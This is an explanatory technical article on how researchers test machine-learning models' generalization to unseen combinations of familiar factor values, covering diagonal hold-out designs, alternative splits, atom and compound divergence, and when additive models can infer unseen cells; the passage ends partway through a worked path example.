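# Testing generalization to unseen combinations of known factor values: diagonal hold-out designs and what they show

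## Factors, values and the question the test asks

Systematic generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to correctly handle inputs that combine familiar properties in ways that don't appear in its training data. For example, a model trained on pictures of red circles and blue squares might be tested on a red square. Researchers measure this ability by keeping some combinations of properties out of the training data and testing the model on those. In a diagonal design, they arrange all the combinations in a square table and hold out whole diagonals, so that every property still appears in training.

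### The grid of combinations

A factor is a property that varies from one input to the next, such as colour or shape. A value is one setting of a factor: red is a value of colour. A combination takes one value from each factor, and with two factors every combination is one cell of a grid. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes, which make nine cells. One way to divide them is this:

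| | square | circle | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | unseen | seen | seen |
| **blue** | seen | unseen | seen |
| **green** | seen | seen | unseen |

A combination is seen if it occurs in the training data and unseen otherwise. Coverage is the share of all combinations that are seen, here six out of nine.

"Combination" refers only to the factors that the experimenter tracks, so one cell can contain many different images. Red circles, for example, can sit on the left or the right, upright or tilted, and the experimenter usually lets such properties vary without labelling them. In one set-up that Uselis and colleagues describe, a four-by-four grid has eight seen cells, each with eight positions and twelve rotations, which gives 768 different training images.

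*On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) uses a larger grid, ten values by ten. Each input is the pixel-by-pixel average of two images from separate datasets, for example a piece of clothing and a handwritten digit. The two factors are then the class of the garment and the class of the digit, each numbered 0 to 9. In training, a garment of class *a* appears only with digits *a* to *a*+4, counting round to 0 after 9. The test pairs it with the other five digits. Garment 7, for instance, appears with digits 7, 8, 9, 0 and 1 in training and with 2 to 6 in the test. Training and test each cover fifty of the hundred combinations, and every garment class and every digit appears in five combinations of each set.

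Each additional factor adds a dimension to the grid, so the number of combinations grows fast. Five factors with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and no training set of natural images comes close to covering a grid of that size. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a web collection of captioned images, and found most of the cells empty. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" hardly ever occur. A model that could handle only the combinations it had seen would often fail.

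### The definition

The label of an input is the correct answer attached to it, in this case a list with one value per factor. Let T be the set of labels that occur in training, and write a test label as y = (y₁, …, y_K) for K factors. Li puts two conditions on the data:

- no test label y is in T;
- for every factor i, some label y′ in T has y′ᵢ = yᵢ.

A model f generalizes systematically if f(x) = y for every test input x. In the small grid, (red, square) is missing from T, but T includes red in (red, circle) and square in (blue, square). Taken literally, the definition fails a model for a single wrong answer, but experimenters report the share of correct answers instead.

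Without the second condition, a model could fail simply because it had never been trained on a value. The condition is weak, though, because a single appearance of a value in one cell is enough to meet it.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state a version for language. No combination may appear in both training and test, and training must include every basic part and every rule for combining parts that the test uses. A grid of colours and shapes has only one rule (the shape has the colour), so the last requirement is always met.

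The literature has no settled name for generalization to unseen combinations of known factor values. The most common name, "compositional generalization", also covers other abilities. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) splits it into five abilities and calls the one at issue here systematicity: someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". It separates this from productivity, which is coping with sequences longer than any in training. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) calls systematicity "feature-combination generalization", and its standard case is training on blue circles and red squares and testing on blue squares. Test procedures also vary, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero and Barbiero, 2025) counts the lack of standard evaluation protocols among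 the main obstacles to measuring compositional generalization.

Both of Li's conditions require knowing what was in the training data. People outside the developer usually don't know this for large pretrained models, and Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, conclude that it is impossible to judge these models' true generalization ability from such tests. This is why so much of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained from scratch on toy images.

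### Three tests that look similar

A test on unseen combinations is easily confused with a test on new inputs that show seen combinations. For example, if the training set included red circles, a new picture of a red circle in a new position still shows a seen combination. Testing on such pictures is an in-distribution test, which shows whether the model learned the combinations in its training set or only memorized particular images.

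If no training picture contained yellow, a yellow square does not meet the second condition, and it is hard to say what a good model should do with it. A classifier that can only answer red, blue or green cannot label its color correctly.

Some factors, such as size, have ordered values. If small, medium and large replace the three shapes, a model trained on small and large must interpolate when tested on medium, and one trained on small and medium must extrapolate when tested on large. In both cases the test value itself is new, whatever colour it is paired with. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built separate splits for interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations from the same image collections. When a value lay outside the training range, their models tended to predict one inside it,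 closer to the training average than the true value was. The models still predicted the other factors in the same image nearly as well as usual. Such errors concern a single value and have little to do with how the factors combine.

When factors are ordered, the same test can include both new values and new combinations of familiar values. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated agent that trains with friction anywhere between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is then a new combination of familiar values, while friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5 contains a new value. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation on an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations of unordered values, extrapolation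 on an ordered factor, and finally entirely new values of an unordered factor. They see no reason to expect standard methods to cope with this last kind at all. If a test mixes new values with new combinations, a low score therefore doesn't show which of the two caused the failure.

### Where the question comes from

The idea predates current models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple connected units. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This need not be true of someone who has only memorized a phrase book, because any page can be learned without the rest. They argued that thought is like real speech in this respect, and that the best explanation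 is that mental representations are built from reusable parts. Networks as they understood them had no such parts, so they concluded that the mind could not be a network of that kind.

They also gave a visual example. They thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. This example can be drawn as a grid, with the larger figure as one factor and the smaller figure as the other. Li's second condition then requires that the square appear as the smaller figure somewhere in training.

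In 1994, Robert Hadley proposed a scale of systematicity. Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of familiar words when each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position, while strong systematicity means handling words in positions they never occupied before. Vegner and colleagues place image tests built from independent factors at the weak end of this scale, since colour always fills the inside of a shape and never, say, its outline. They also stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, whereas a benchmark measures behaviour. A model that passes a grid test has shown a fairly modest version of the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn thought important.

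Hupkes and colleagues argue, plausibly, that any model that gets something right outside its training set must have recombined some parts by some rule. It remains open whether the model's parts and rules are the ones people believe underlie the data.

The modern wave of testing began with Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their SCAN data set has 20,910 short commands, such as "jump twice", each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. They trained recurrent networks, the standard tool for sequences at the time, and divided the commands in several ways. The best network for each division got:

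- 99.8% right on a random fifth of the commands;
- 20.8% on commands that need longer action sequences than any in training;
- 90.3% on composed commands with "turn left", when training had shown that phrase only by itself;
- 1.2% on composed commands with "jump", under the same restriction.

The result for longer sequences is about productivity. The other two restricted divisions are close to a grid with verbs as rows and modifiers as columns, where one row has only a single filled cell. "Turn left" was much easier than "jump". Lake and Baroni point out that the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice with it. The action of jumping occurred only with the bare command. Both phrases had been "seen" in the sense of the definition, so having been seen does not fully explain the difference.

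Small models trained on these tests in the ordinary way still make many errors, and changes to the training data can make a very large difference. Fu and Liu tuned two language models of seven and eight billion parameters on SCAN and got 12 to 23% on longer sequences and 69 to 79% on "turn left". *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports zero on "jump" for two-layer transformers. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on SCAN for a system trained on randomly generated grammars. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that more varied training examples raised transformers from about 2% to above 90% on new sentence structures in COGS, another benchmark. None of these figures sets an upper limit for the largest models of 2026.

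### Why a random split cannot settle it

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the inputs and set some aside. Suppose each cell of the small grid has ten pictures and a random fifth of all pictures go into the test set. Red squares would be unseen in training only if all ten landed in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million. In practice, the training set contains every combination, so the test is in-distribution. A model could score 100% by treating "red square" as one indivisible class, unrelated to "red circle", like an entry in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

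The case is less clear-cut when each input is its own combination. SCAN contains every command once, so a random split holds out whole commands, but not necessarily their parts. When Lake and Baroni trained on a random 2% of the commands, every test command without an "and" or "after" also occurred in the training set, alone or as half of a longer command, eight times on average. The network got 54% of new commands right with 2% of the commands and 93% with 4%. This is real generalization, and they call it an important positive result, but joining familiar halves is enough to achieve much of it.

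Schott and colleagues used image datasets that contain every combination of values for five or more factors. They too treat the random split only as a baseline, because each value will almost certainly have appeared in training in some combination. Scores were lower on systematic splits than on this baseline. For new combinations, the drop ranged from slight on generated celebrity faces to large on photographs of real objects on a robot arm, and the random-split score alone would not have predicted its size.

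Video-game benchmarks often have a similar weakness. A program generates each level from a random seed, and the researcher trains on some seeds and tests on others. Kirk and colleagues object that the researcher controls only the seed, so it is difficult to check that a test level contains a new combination. Checking this requires factors that the researcher can set directly.

### What the model has to do

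The grid fixes which inputs are new. It leaves open what the model should do with them, and there are three common choices.

In most experiments on grids, the model has to name the value of each factor. The network used by Uselis and colleagues has a shared body and a separate output for each factor, so for a red square it should give "red" on one output and "square" on the other. It can therefore get one factor right and the other wrong. When the factors are ordered, the model may estimate a number instead, as in the work of Schott and colleagues, and its errors can then be measured by their size.

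In other tests, the model answers questions about an image. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of the combinations of object properties for the test, trains on smaller and smaller parts of the rest, and scores the answers. A single question may involve only one factor, and guessing gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, so these scores aren't directly comparable with scores for naming every factor.

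Image generation reverses the task. The model receives "red" and "square" and has to produce the pixels, or it receives a picture of two objects and has to swap their colours without changing anything else. The unseen combination is now in the request, and a person or a second model has to judge whether the resulting picture shows a red square.

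## How diagonal and other hold-out sets are built

A diagonal design needs two factors with the same number of values, n, and a way to produce inputs for any cell on demand, such as a program that draws pictures. The experimenter then does five things:

1. Number the values of each factor from 0 to n − 1.
2. Sort the cells into n diagonals. For each shift s from 0 to n − 1, diagonal s consists of the cells (i, i + s), counting round to 0 after n − 1.
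3. Keep k of the diagonals for training and hold out the other n − k for the test.
4. Draw the same number of inputs for every kept cell, and let all other properties vary freely.
5. Use the same total number of training inputs whatever k is.

Each cell (i, j) lies on exactly one diagonal, the one whose shift is j − i (plus n if that is negative). Uselis and colleagues call this the (n, k) framework, where coverage is k/n. They always keep shifts 0 to k − 1 so that anyone can rebuild the same split. When a factor has more than n values, they pick n evenly spread ones, such as every fourth of 40 orientations when n is 10.

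If the total number of training images isn't fixed, holding out more diagonals also shrinks the training set, and either change could lower the score. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) train image generators on ten-by-ten grids with 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals held out, adding images to the remaining cells to keep the total fixed. With 10,000 training images, each remaining cell gets 100 images when no diagonals are held out and 500 when eight are. Each single value appears in 1,000 images in both cases.

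If the total number of training images is fixed, a model trained at lower coverage sees more images of each combination in its training set. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, vary coverage and the number of images per combination separately, which is one way to tell their effects apart.

### Why the counts come out even

Row i of the grid holds all combinations with value i of the first factor. Every diagonal crosses row i exactly once, at (i, i + s), and column j exactly once, at (j − s, j). With k diagonals in the training set, every value of either factor therefore occurs in k training cells and n − k test cells.

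There are nk training cells and n(n − k) test cells. If inputs are spread evenly over the cells within each set, a given value appears in k/(nk) = 1/n of the training inputs and (n − k)/(n(n − k)) = 1/n of the test inputs. Each value is therefore equally common in both sets, although the sets share no combinations.

This means a lower score on the test set can't come from an excess of rare values there. It also can't come from the model favouring one answer, because a model that always answers "red" gets the colour right equally often on both sets.

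In the three-by-three grid, number red, blue and green 0, 1 and 2, and do the same with square, circle and triangle. The diagonals are then:

- diagonal 0: red square, blue circle, green triangle;
- diagonal 1: red circle, blue triangle, green square;
- diagonal 2: red triangle, blue square, green circle.

Holding out diagonal 0 gives n = 3 and k = 2. With 600 training images, each of the six seen cells gets 100, so every colour and every shape appears in 200 images. In a test set of 300 images, each colour and shape appears in 100, which is a third of the images, as in training.

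Li's grid pairs 10 garments with 10 digits and keeps diagonals 0 to 4 for training, so n = 10 and k = 5. Digit 2, for example, appears with garments 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2 in training and with garments 3 to 7 in the test. The training and test sets are the same size only because k is half of n. With k = 9, the grid would have 90 training cells and 10 test cells.

If the values have no natural order, their numbering is arbitrary, and a different numbering holds out different combinations with the same counts. But some numberings are worse than others. In one task that Jeong and colleagues use, the factors are the colours of a sphere and a cube, both from the same list of ten. If both factors use the same numbering, diagonal 0 contains exactly the pictures in which the two colours match. A model trained without these pictures might fail simply because it has never had to draw two objects in the same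 colour.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. If the factors are the positions of two figures and training covers only a thin band around diagonal 0, the figures always overlap heavily, and no training picture shows all of the figure behind. Numbering one factor's values in random order usually avoids such problems.

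### Other shapes on the same grid

Many experiments hold out something other than diagonals. The ten-by-ten grid is a convenient place to compare them.

The smallest useful training set is one row plus one column. In the main example of Wiedemer and colleagues, every training picture has two figures, and one of them is always in its basic form (an orange triangle or a red circle) while the other varies. On a ten-by-ten grid this fills 19 cells, the fewest that can link every value to every other through shared values. The set is very lopsided, however, because the basic value of each factor occurs in ten of the 19 cells and every other value in just one. If the remaining 81 cells form the test set, the basic values never appear in it.

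Li also tries a split in which one value of the first factor occurs in a single training cell, and the other nine cells of its row form the test set. The training set covers 91% of the cells, but every test input contains the value that appears least often in training. SCAN's "jump" split is similar.

A held-out block removes all combinations of certain values of one factor with certain values of the other. In one of Li's splits, the block is the 25 cells where both values are 5 or higher. Values 0 to 4 then occur in ten training cells each and values 5 to 9 in five, while the test contains only values 5 to 9. Camposampiero and Barbiero use blocks that remove about 60% of the pairs of values, and they note that the size and position of a block are also free choices. On Li's grid, an eight-by-eight block would remove a similar share, and the values inside it would occur in two training cells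 each, against ten for the others.

If the factors are ordered, a block can sit at the far end of both ranges and form a corner, such as everything that is both large and far to the right. This is the composition split of Schott and colleagues, one of four ways in which they divide each image collection:

- composition: leave a corner out of training;
- interpolation: leave out single values at regular intervals within each range;
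- extrapolation: leave out all values above a threshold;
- random: shuffle the images and divide them.

Every split uses around 30% of the images for training, so differences between splits don't come from the amount of data. Holding out a corner, like holding out any block, leaves some factor values with fewer training images than others. It also makes the test values all high, while the training values are lower on average. If models' predictions shift towards the training average in an unfamiliar corner, as they did with new values, that shift causes part of the error there, and would do so even if the models had no difficulty combining factors.

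The experimenter can also draw the training cells at random. If 50 cells are drawn from a 10-by-10 grid, each value occurs in five training cells on average, but counts of three or seven are common. If only 20 are drawn, about two of the twenty values will typically be missing from training, so some test cells will contain unseen values rather than just unseen combinations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, prevent this in a study where a robot has to put one of four objects into one of four containers. They draw tasks at random but require every object and every container to appear at least once, and they keep the total number of demonstrations fixed. For three factors, they also use a set from the theory of experimental design, with 16 of the 64 tasks chosen so that every pair of values from different factors occurs exactly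 once.

In *Imagine the Unseen World*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023) ensure that every factor value appears in training. They begin the training set with a core set, the smallest set of combinations that contains every value at least once. On a square grid, the core set is always a single diagonal if the values are numbered suitably. They reserve 20% of the remaining combinations for testing, then add a random share of the rest to the training set. This share, called the α-rating, is 0.6 for an easy split, 0.4 for a medium split and 0.2 for a hard split. On a ten-by-ten grid, that gives 10 core cells, 18 test cells and about 43, 29 or 14 extra training cells.

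This design keeps the test set the same as coverage changes. In a diagonal design, every change of k also changes the test set, so scores for different k come from different combinations. The drawbacks are that the random share leaves some values more common than others, and some combinations end up in neither the training set nor the test set.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* uses a similar design, with training sets that cover 80%, 40% or 20% of all combinations. For one of its three image collections, models trained on these sets handled new combinations as well as old ones, so the researchers cut the shares to 10%, 5% and 1%.

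At the other extreme, some experiments hold out only one or a few pairs. *Complexity Induction* (2026) crosses three shapes with four colours and removes two of the twelve cells, red circles and yellow triangles in one version and green circles and blue triangles in another. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) removes four pairings of digit colour and background colour, which excludes 40 of the 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. Training stays nearly balanced in such designs, but the test can be very narrow. For example, neither version of the shape test includes rectangles. A score from two cells may depend on peculiarities of those cells, so it makes sense to repeat the test with two others.

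### Atom and compound divergence

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) propose a way to quantify these differences. They call the basic parts of an input atoms and the ways of joining them compounds. They argue that a good test should keep the frequencies of atoms close to those in training while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible. In a grid, the atoms are the factor values and the compounds are their combinations.

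Both scores use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of how much two distributions overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₓ pₓ^α · qₓ^(1−α)

Here pₓ is the share of item x in training, qₓ is its share in the test, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if all shares are the same and 0 if no item occurs in both sets. The two divergences are:

- atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C_0.5, computed on the shares of atoms;
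- compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C_0.1, computed on the shares of compounds.

A weight of α = 0.5 treats the training and test sets alike. With α = 0.1, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. For example, a compound that makes up 10% of both sets adds 0.1 to the sum under either weight. If its training share falls to 0.1%, it adds 0.063 with α = 0.1 but only 0.01 with α = 0.5.

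An even diagonal design gets the ideal score on both atom divergence (D_A) and compound divergence (D_C). Each of the 2n atoms makes up 1/(2n) of all atoms in both training and test, so every term of the sum is (1/(2n))^0.5 · (1/(2n))^0.5 = 1/(2n). The 2n terms add up to 1, which gives D_A = 0. For compounds, each training cell has a share of 1/(nk) in training and 0 in the test, and each test cell has a share of 0 in training and 1/(n(n − k)) in the test. Every term contains a zero, so the sum is 0 and D_C = 1.

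The second score is sensitive to small errors in the split. If 1% of the training images mistakenly come from the test cells, spread evenly across them, the sum rises from 0 to 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, and compound divergence drops from 1 to 0.37. This steep drop seems appropriate, since the test is supposed to use only unseen combinations.

All other shapes also have a compound divergence of 1, because their training and test cells never overlap, but they differ in atom divergence. The figures below are for a ten-by-ten grid where every cell has the same number of inputs and all cells not used for training form the test set.

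| Split | Training cells | Training cells per value | Atom divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| five diagonals kept | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 cells drawn at random | 50 | 5 on average | about 0.05 |
| one row plus one column | 19 | 10 for the basic values, 1 for the rest | 0.31 |
| five-by-five block or corner held out | 75 | 10 or 5 | 0.42 |
| one row cut to a single cell | 91 | 1 for one value, 9 or 10 for the rest | 0.48 |
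| one cell held out | 99 | 10 or 9 | 0.70 |

Keysers and colleagues accept an atom divergence of at most 0.02, so by their standard even the typical random draw is too uneven. The single held-out cell has the highest divergence because its test set contains only two of the twenty values, although its training set is almost perfectly balanced. A high atom divergence can thus come from either the training set or the test set, and one can't tell which from the divergence alone.

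The two scores also don't measure how hard a balanced test is. A diagonal design gets 0 and 1 whether k is 1 or n − 1. So does a training set made of two five-by-five blocks, one with values 0 to 4 of both factors and one with values 5 to 9, even though no training example combines a value from one block with a value from the other.

Keysers and colleagues developed the measure for language, where nobody can list all the cells. Their atoms are the rules that generate a question, and their compounds are groups of rules that apply together. To build a split, a program starts with two empty sets and adds examples one at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences close to their targets. It can remove examples if it gets stuck. The highest compound divergence they reached was about 0.7, both on SCAN and on CFQ, their own set of about 239,000 questions, presumably because each question contains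 many overlapping compounds, so nearly every test question shares some with the training set. For comparison, a random split of SCAN has a compound divergence of 0.05, and a split by length of the action sequence has 0.44.

The method is also useful for grids that the experimenter can't fill at will. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to kitchen videos labeled with 97 verbs and 300 nouns. A diagonal hold-out isn't possible there because many of the 29,100 pairs never occur in a kitchen. The resulting split has an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) relaxes the rule for atoms, requiring only that each one appear in training at least once. This allows more new compounds but no longer guarantees that the parts are equally familiar.

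### Ordered factors

A corner only makes sense if the values have an order, so Schott and colleagues never split along shape. Diagonals have the opposite weakness because they treat values as unordered labels. If the values do have an order, a held-out cell has neighbours that the model may be able to use.

Suppose the factors are the size of a circle and its horizontal position, and only diagonal 0 is missing from the ten-by-ten grid. Training never includes size 4 at position 4, but it does include size 4 at positions 3 and 5, and sizes 3 and 5 at position 4. The model can get the missing cell right by blending these neighbours, without having separated size from position.

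Current image generators can easily interpolate along a single factor. Sethi and colleagues trained theirs on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. For radii between those values, 96.8% of the circles were correct, compared with 51.5% for radii outside the range. A model could therefore fill in one missing diagonal of an ordered grid by interpolating from neighboring cells, so a high score on that diagonal is weak evidence of systematic generalization.

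Holding out several adjacent diagonals leaves a wider gap in the training data, but the kind of generalization tested then depends on how the diagonals wrap round at the edges. With diagonals 0 to 4 in training, size 0 occurs at positions 0 to 4, and its test positions, 5 to 9, all lie outside that training range. Size 7 occurs at positions 7, 8, 9, 0 and 1, so its test positions, 2 to 6, lie between positions used in training. In this grid, the test cells for sizes 0 to 5 resemble extrapolation and those for sizes 6 to 9 resemble interpolation. The average score therefore mixes 30 cells of the first kind with 20 of the second, although every individual size and position appears in training.

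Without the wrap, the values would not all occur equally often in training. If training covers only the cells where size and position differ by at most 2, the middle values occur in five training cells each, but the lowest and highest in only three. Shuffling the order of the values before drawing the diagonals keeps these counts equal, but it scatters the held-out cells among seen ones and makes blending easier again.

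The wrap does no harm if the factor itself is circular. For example, Jeong and colleagues use the direction of one sphere from another as one factor, with ten sectors around a full circle, so the last sector is next to the first. Even then, a model may fail to generalize across a wide gap. Sethi and colleagues left out all rotations within 45 degrees of upright, with training angles on both sides of the gap. Four of ten training runs had an average error below 2 degrees in the gap, but three others were off by more than 30 degrees near its middle.

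Jeong and colleagues pair direction with colour, and number of objects with colour. Colour has no order in their design, so a model can blend between neighbouring values on only one axis. A model that has never drawn four red spheres may have drawn three and five red ones, but it has no neighbouring colours to blend between.

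## Why every value must appear in training, and why that is not enough

Li's second condition, that every value in the test also occurs in training, rules out failures unrelated to combining values. Suppose a classifier has one output per colour and no training picture is yellow. The correct "yellow" output is then low for every picture, so training only pushes that output down. No example links it to yellow things.

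Li checked this with an experiment that involves no combinations. The images came from two collections of ten classes each, one of clothing and one of colour photographs. The networks trained on the first five classes of a collection and then classified images from the other five. Accuracy was 0.0%, both for networks whose ten outputs shared their hidden layers and for sets of ten separate networks, one per class. Random guessing among the five new classes would have scored 20%, but the networks never chose a new class for any test image. They had no bias terms (constants added to the outputs whatever the input), so low biases can't explain the result.

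A better learner couldn't do much more than guess. Suppose yellow and purple are missing from training. If the experimenter swaps their names, the training set stays the same, so a learner that gets yellow right under one naming gets it wrong under the other. With only one missing value, a model might find the answer by elimination, but that is a different skill from recombining familiar values. Words in the input have the same problem. A network usually starts with random numbers for each word and adjusts them when the word occurs, so a word that never occurs keeps its random numbers.

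*What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) makes the same requirement an explicit assumption of its theory and notes that a small number of examples can meet it. With |A| possible first parts and |B| possible second parts, there are |A| · |B| combinations, but on the order of |A| + |B| examples can be enough. On a ten-by-ten grid, the ten cells of a single diagonal meet the requirement.

### A single diagonal

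Suppose the training set is diagonal 0 of the small grid: red squares, blue circles and green triangles. This split gets perfect divergence scores, but colour and shape never vary separately, so the colour of a training picture determines its shape. Statisticians call two such factors perfectly confounded.

A network with one output for colour and one for shape can base either output on either property and still get every training picture right. This allows four different rules, which disagree only on unseen combinations:

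| Colour output depends on | Shape output depends on | Answer for a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| colour | shape | red circle |
| colour | colour | red square |
| shape | shape | blue circle |
| shape | colour | blue square |

More pictures of the same three combinations can't distinguish between these rules, because all four fit every such picture. Uselis and colleagues saw this when they trained on single diagonals. Even with four times as many training images, a large gap remained. If a network passes the test after such training, its success comes from something other than the training set, such as its architecture or what it learned earlier.

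Earlier learning matters in a recent example with satellite images. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, train models to outline all buildings that fit a description, such as "flat roof industrial building". They keep only four pairs of roof type and building use for training:

- hipped roof and residential;
- gable roof and commercial;
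- flat roof and industrial;
- other roof and public.

No value repeats, so these pairs form a single diagonal of a four-by-four grid. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the outlines match the right buildings. After fine-tuning on this split, SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects described in words, scored 15.0 on seen pairs and 4.0 on unseen pairs. A modified version by Wang and colleagues, which compares the image with each part of the description separately and requires all parts to match, scored 16.8 on seen pairs and 7.1 on unseen pairs.

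The four pairs alone give a model no way to separate a flat roof from industrial use. But SAM 3 had already been pretrained on a much broader set of images and text before it was fine-tuned on these pairs. Its pretraining data may well have included houses with flat roofs or factories with gable roofs. If so, "flat roof" and "industrial" already had separate meanings for the model, and some of the "unseen" pairs may not have been new to it. The paper doesn't report what the pretraining covered, so its scores can't show how much a model can learn from a single diagonal.

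The fine-tuning data may also have been less confounded than the list suggests. Many training labels include only one attribute, such as "flat roof building". Wang and colleagues write that they removed all other pairs from training, but their labelling rule adds a two-attribute label only if a building's pair is one of the four, which would be an unnecessary condition if no other pairs were left. If flat-roofed houses stayed in the training images under the label "flat roof building", the models could have learned the two factors separately from those images.

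The scores do look like the result of confounding. Wang and colleagues also divide each model's score on unseen pairs by its score on the harder of the two attributes alone. This ratio is 0.533 for SAM 3 and 0.959 for the modified version, so both models scored about 7.5 on the harder attribute. They were thus about equally good at recognizing that attribute, but the modified version was better at combining it with the other. SAM 3 also scored twice as high on seen pairs as on the harder attribute alone, as one would expect if a building's use helped the model predict its roof type, or the reverse.

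The gap was much smaller in a second test, on photographs of everyday objects, where SAM 3 scored 42.2 on seen pairs of attributes such as colour and material, and 37.9 on unseen pairs. Pretraining probably covers such objects better than roofs seen from above. But the training set here had a random tenth of all pairs instead of a diagonal, so the shape of the split could also explain the difference.

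### When an unseen output follows from the seen ones

How much do the factors have to vary separately? For additive models, this question has an exact answer. An additive model gives every combination a sum of one contribution per value:

output(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The output can be a single number or a list of numbers. If the model's outputs are correct for all seen combinations, and the correct outputs for unseen combinations are sums of the same kind, which of those correct outputs can we work out?

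Take the small grid with diagonal 0 held out, so that red squares are unseen. Red circles, green circles and green squares are seen, and

(red + circle) − (green + circle) + (green + square) = red + square.

Circle and green cancel. Nobody has to know what red contributes by itself.

To find out when such a sum exists, we can draw a dot for every value and a line between two dots for every training combination. In the example, a path leads from red to circle to green to square. If we add up the outputs for the combinations along the path with alternating signs, starting with a plus, each value between the two ends occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain. Every line joins a colour and a shape, so a path from a colour to a shape always has an odd number of lines, and the last sign is also a plus.

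If no path connects a colour and a shape, the training data don't determine the output for that combination. The dots then fall into separate parts with no lines between them. Suppose we add 1 to the contribution of every colour in the part that contains red, and subtract 1 from the contribution of every shape in it. All training outputs stay the same, because every training combination has either both of its values in this part or neither. But the output for red with any shape from another part goes up by 1.

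An unseen output therefore follows from the training set if and only if its two values lie in the same connected part. If there is only one part, the training set forms a connected grid and all unseen outputs follow. A single diagonal has n parts of two values each, so no unseen output follows.

A split is easy to check by starting from any value, marking all values that occur with it in training, then marking all values that occur with those, and repeating until no new values turn up. Any value still unmarked belongs to another part.

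### Which cells connect a grid

An n-by-n grid has 2n values, and each training combination can merge at most two groups of connected values into one. Connecting all the values therefore takes at least 2n − 1 cells, the number in one row plus one column.

Diagonals 0 and 1 together have 20 cells. Value 0 of the first factor occurs with values 0 and 1 of the second, value 1 with values 1 and 2, and so on, up to value 9, which occurs with values 9 and 0. These pairings link all twenty values of the two factors in a single ring, so the outputs for the 80 unseen combinations follow from the 20 seen ones.

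Diagonals 0 and 5 also have 20 cells, and every value again occurs in two of them. But values 0 and 5 of the first factor occur only with values 0 and 5 of the second, and the other values pair up in the same way. The training cells therefore form five separate groups, each containing all four combinations of two values of each factor. Every unseen combination pairs values from different groups, so the training cells don't determine any of the 80 unseen outputs.

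The number of parts is the largest whole number that divides n and all the differences between the diagonals' shifts. With n = 10, shifts 0 and 5 give 5 parts, and shifts 0 and 2 give 2. If n is a prime number, such as 7 or 11, any two diagonals connect the grid.

| Training set on a ten-by-ten grid | Seen cells | Parts | Unseen outputs that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 of 90 |
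| one row plus one column | 19 | 1 | 81 of 81 |
| diagonals 0 and 1 | 20 | 1 | 80 of 80 |
| diagonals 0 and 2 | 20 | 2 | 30 of 80 |
| diagonals 0 and 5 | 20 | 5 | 0 of 80 |
| diagonals 0 to 4 | 50 | 1 | 50 of 50 |
| diagonals 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 50 | 2 | 0 of 50 |

The last two rows have the same coverage, counts per value and divergence scores, but an additive model can work out every unseen output in one case and none in the other. Li, like Uselis and colleagues, keeps neighbouring diagonals, so the problem doesn't arise in their experiments once k is at least 2. It could easily arise if someone spaces the diagonals evenly to avoid wide gaps between ordered values.

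Random draws can also leave a grid disconnected. In Kim and colleagues' hard split on a ten-by-ten grid, only about 14 random cells link the ten pairs of the core diagonal, and the chance that at least one pair is linked to no other is roughly three in ten.

Even in a connected grid, small errors can add up along a path. With diagonals 0 and 1, the shortest path for cell (0, 5) uses nine seen cells:

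(0, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) − (2, 2) + (2, 3) − (3, 3) + (3, 4) − (4, 4) + (4, 5)

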